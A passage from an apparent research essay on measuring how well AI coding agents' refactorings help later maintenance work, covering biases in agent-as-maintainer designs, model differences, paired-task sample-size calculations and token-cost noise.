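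Pan and colleagues reasonably see this as an agent fixing symptoms. But a developer who inherited the agent's version would probably have noticed that `xrange` was missing and written something else. To avoid this bias, designers could take only the descriptions of later features from the project's history and have the second agent write all the code.

### Agents in place of human maintainers

The second agent also has to respond to structure in roughly the way human maintainers do, but it may not. An agent can search a whole repository for a word in a second, so a file's folder may make no difference to it, though it matters to a person browsing the project. Clear names could matter more to the agent than tidy folders, as in the BCEL task. A reorganisation that helps people could then score zero.

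The effect of agent-written code on later work may also differ between agents. On the 406 shared tasks in CodeThread, the solve rate on agent-written code was 9.6 points lower for GLM 4.7 and 6.2 points lower for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but unchanged for GPT-5. Each model worked on its own earlier code, so the gap could reflect how the model writes code or how well it works with existing code. Having several other models work on each model's code would separate these explanations.

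The direct test would be to give developers and agents the same later tasks on the same versions and see whether the two groups rank the versions in the same order. None of these studies does this. Patel and colleagues considered having developers build on the agents' code but decided they would need too many. A smaller sample might be enough to check whether the rankings agree. If agents will do most of a project's future maintenance, their success matters in its own right, but people who review the changes still have to understand the code.

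### How many tasks it takes

Suppose a good refactoring raises the second agent's success rate from 50% to 55%. If the designers used different tasks for each version, they would need about 1,560 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Using the same tasks on both versions is much more efficient, because only the tasks with different outcomes affect the comparison. In the 619 SWE-Maintain pairs where the inherited code passed its tests, 89 pairs, or 14.4%, had different outcomes. With that share, the calculation is:

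```text
pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × (share that differ − difference²) / difference²
             = 7.84 × (0.144 − 0.05²) / 0.05²
             ≈ 440
```

The constant 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection.

This assumes that the pairs are independent, but later tasks on the same refactoring tend to succeed or fail together. With five tasks per refactoring and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the number needed rises by 40%, to about 620 pairs from 124 refactorings. Running each task on all three versions would take about 1,860 attempts and cost less than $4,000 at $2 per attempt, which is within the range that Orlanski and colleagues report for one checkpoint. Writing 620 later tasks with fair hidden tests would be far more expensive.

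The real effect may also be smaller than five points. The gaps of 5.5 and 5.6 points between human and agent code came at least partly from faulty behaviour, and cleaner code made no difference to the pass rate in the minimal pairs. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 2,800 pairs, even if they were independent. Designers could improve their chances of detecting an effect by choosing later tasks that the second agent solves about half the time, since tasks it nearly always solves can't show much benefit.

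Cost may be a more sensitive measure than success, but it is noisy. In the minimal-pair experiment, the most expensive of ten identical runs typically used 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest. Failed runs also stop at different stages, so Pan and colleagues compare effort only on tasks the agent solved from both starting points. A small saving could still be worthwhile on a busy project. If a refactoring costs $5 and makes each later $2 task 7% cheaper, it pays for itself after 36 tasks.

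These sample sizes are for judging an agent by its average over many refactorings. Judging a single refactoring as precisely would take hundreds of later tasks in one repository, more than most projects could describe in advance.
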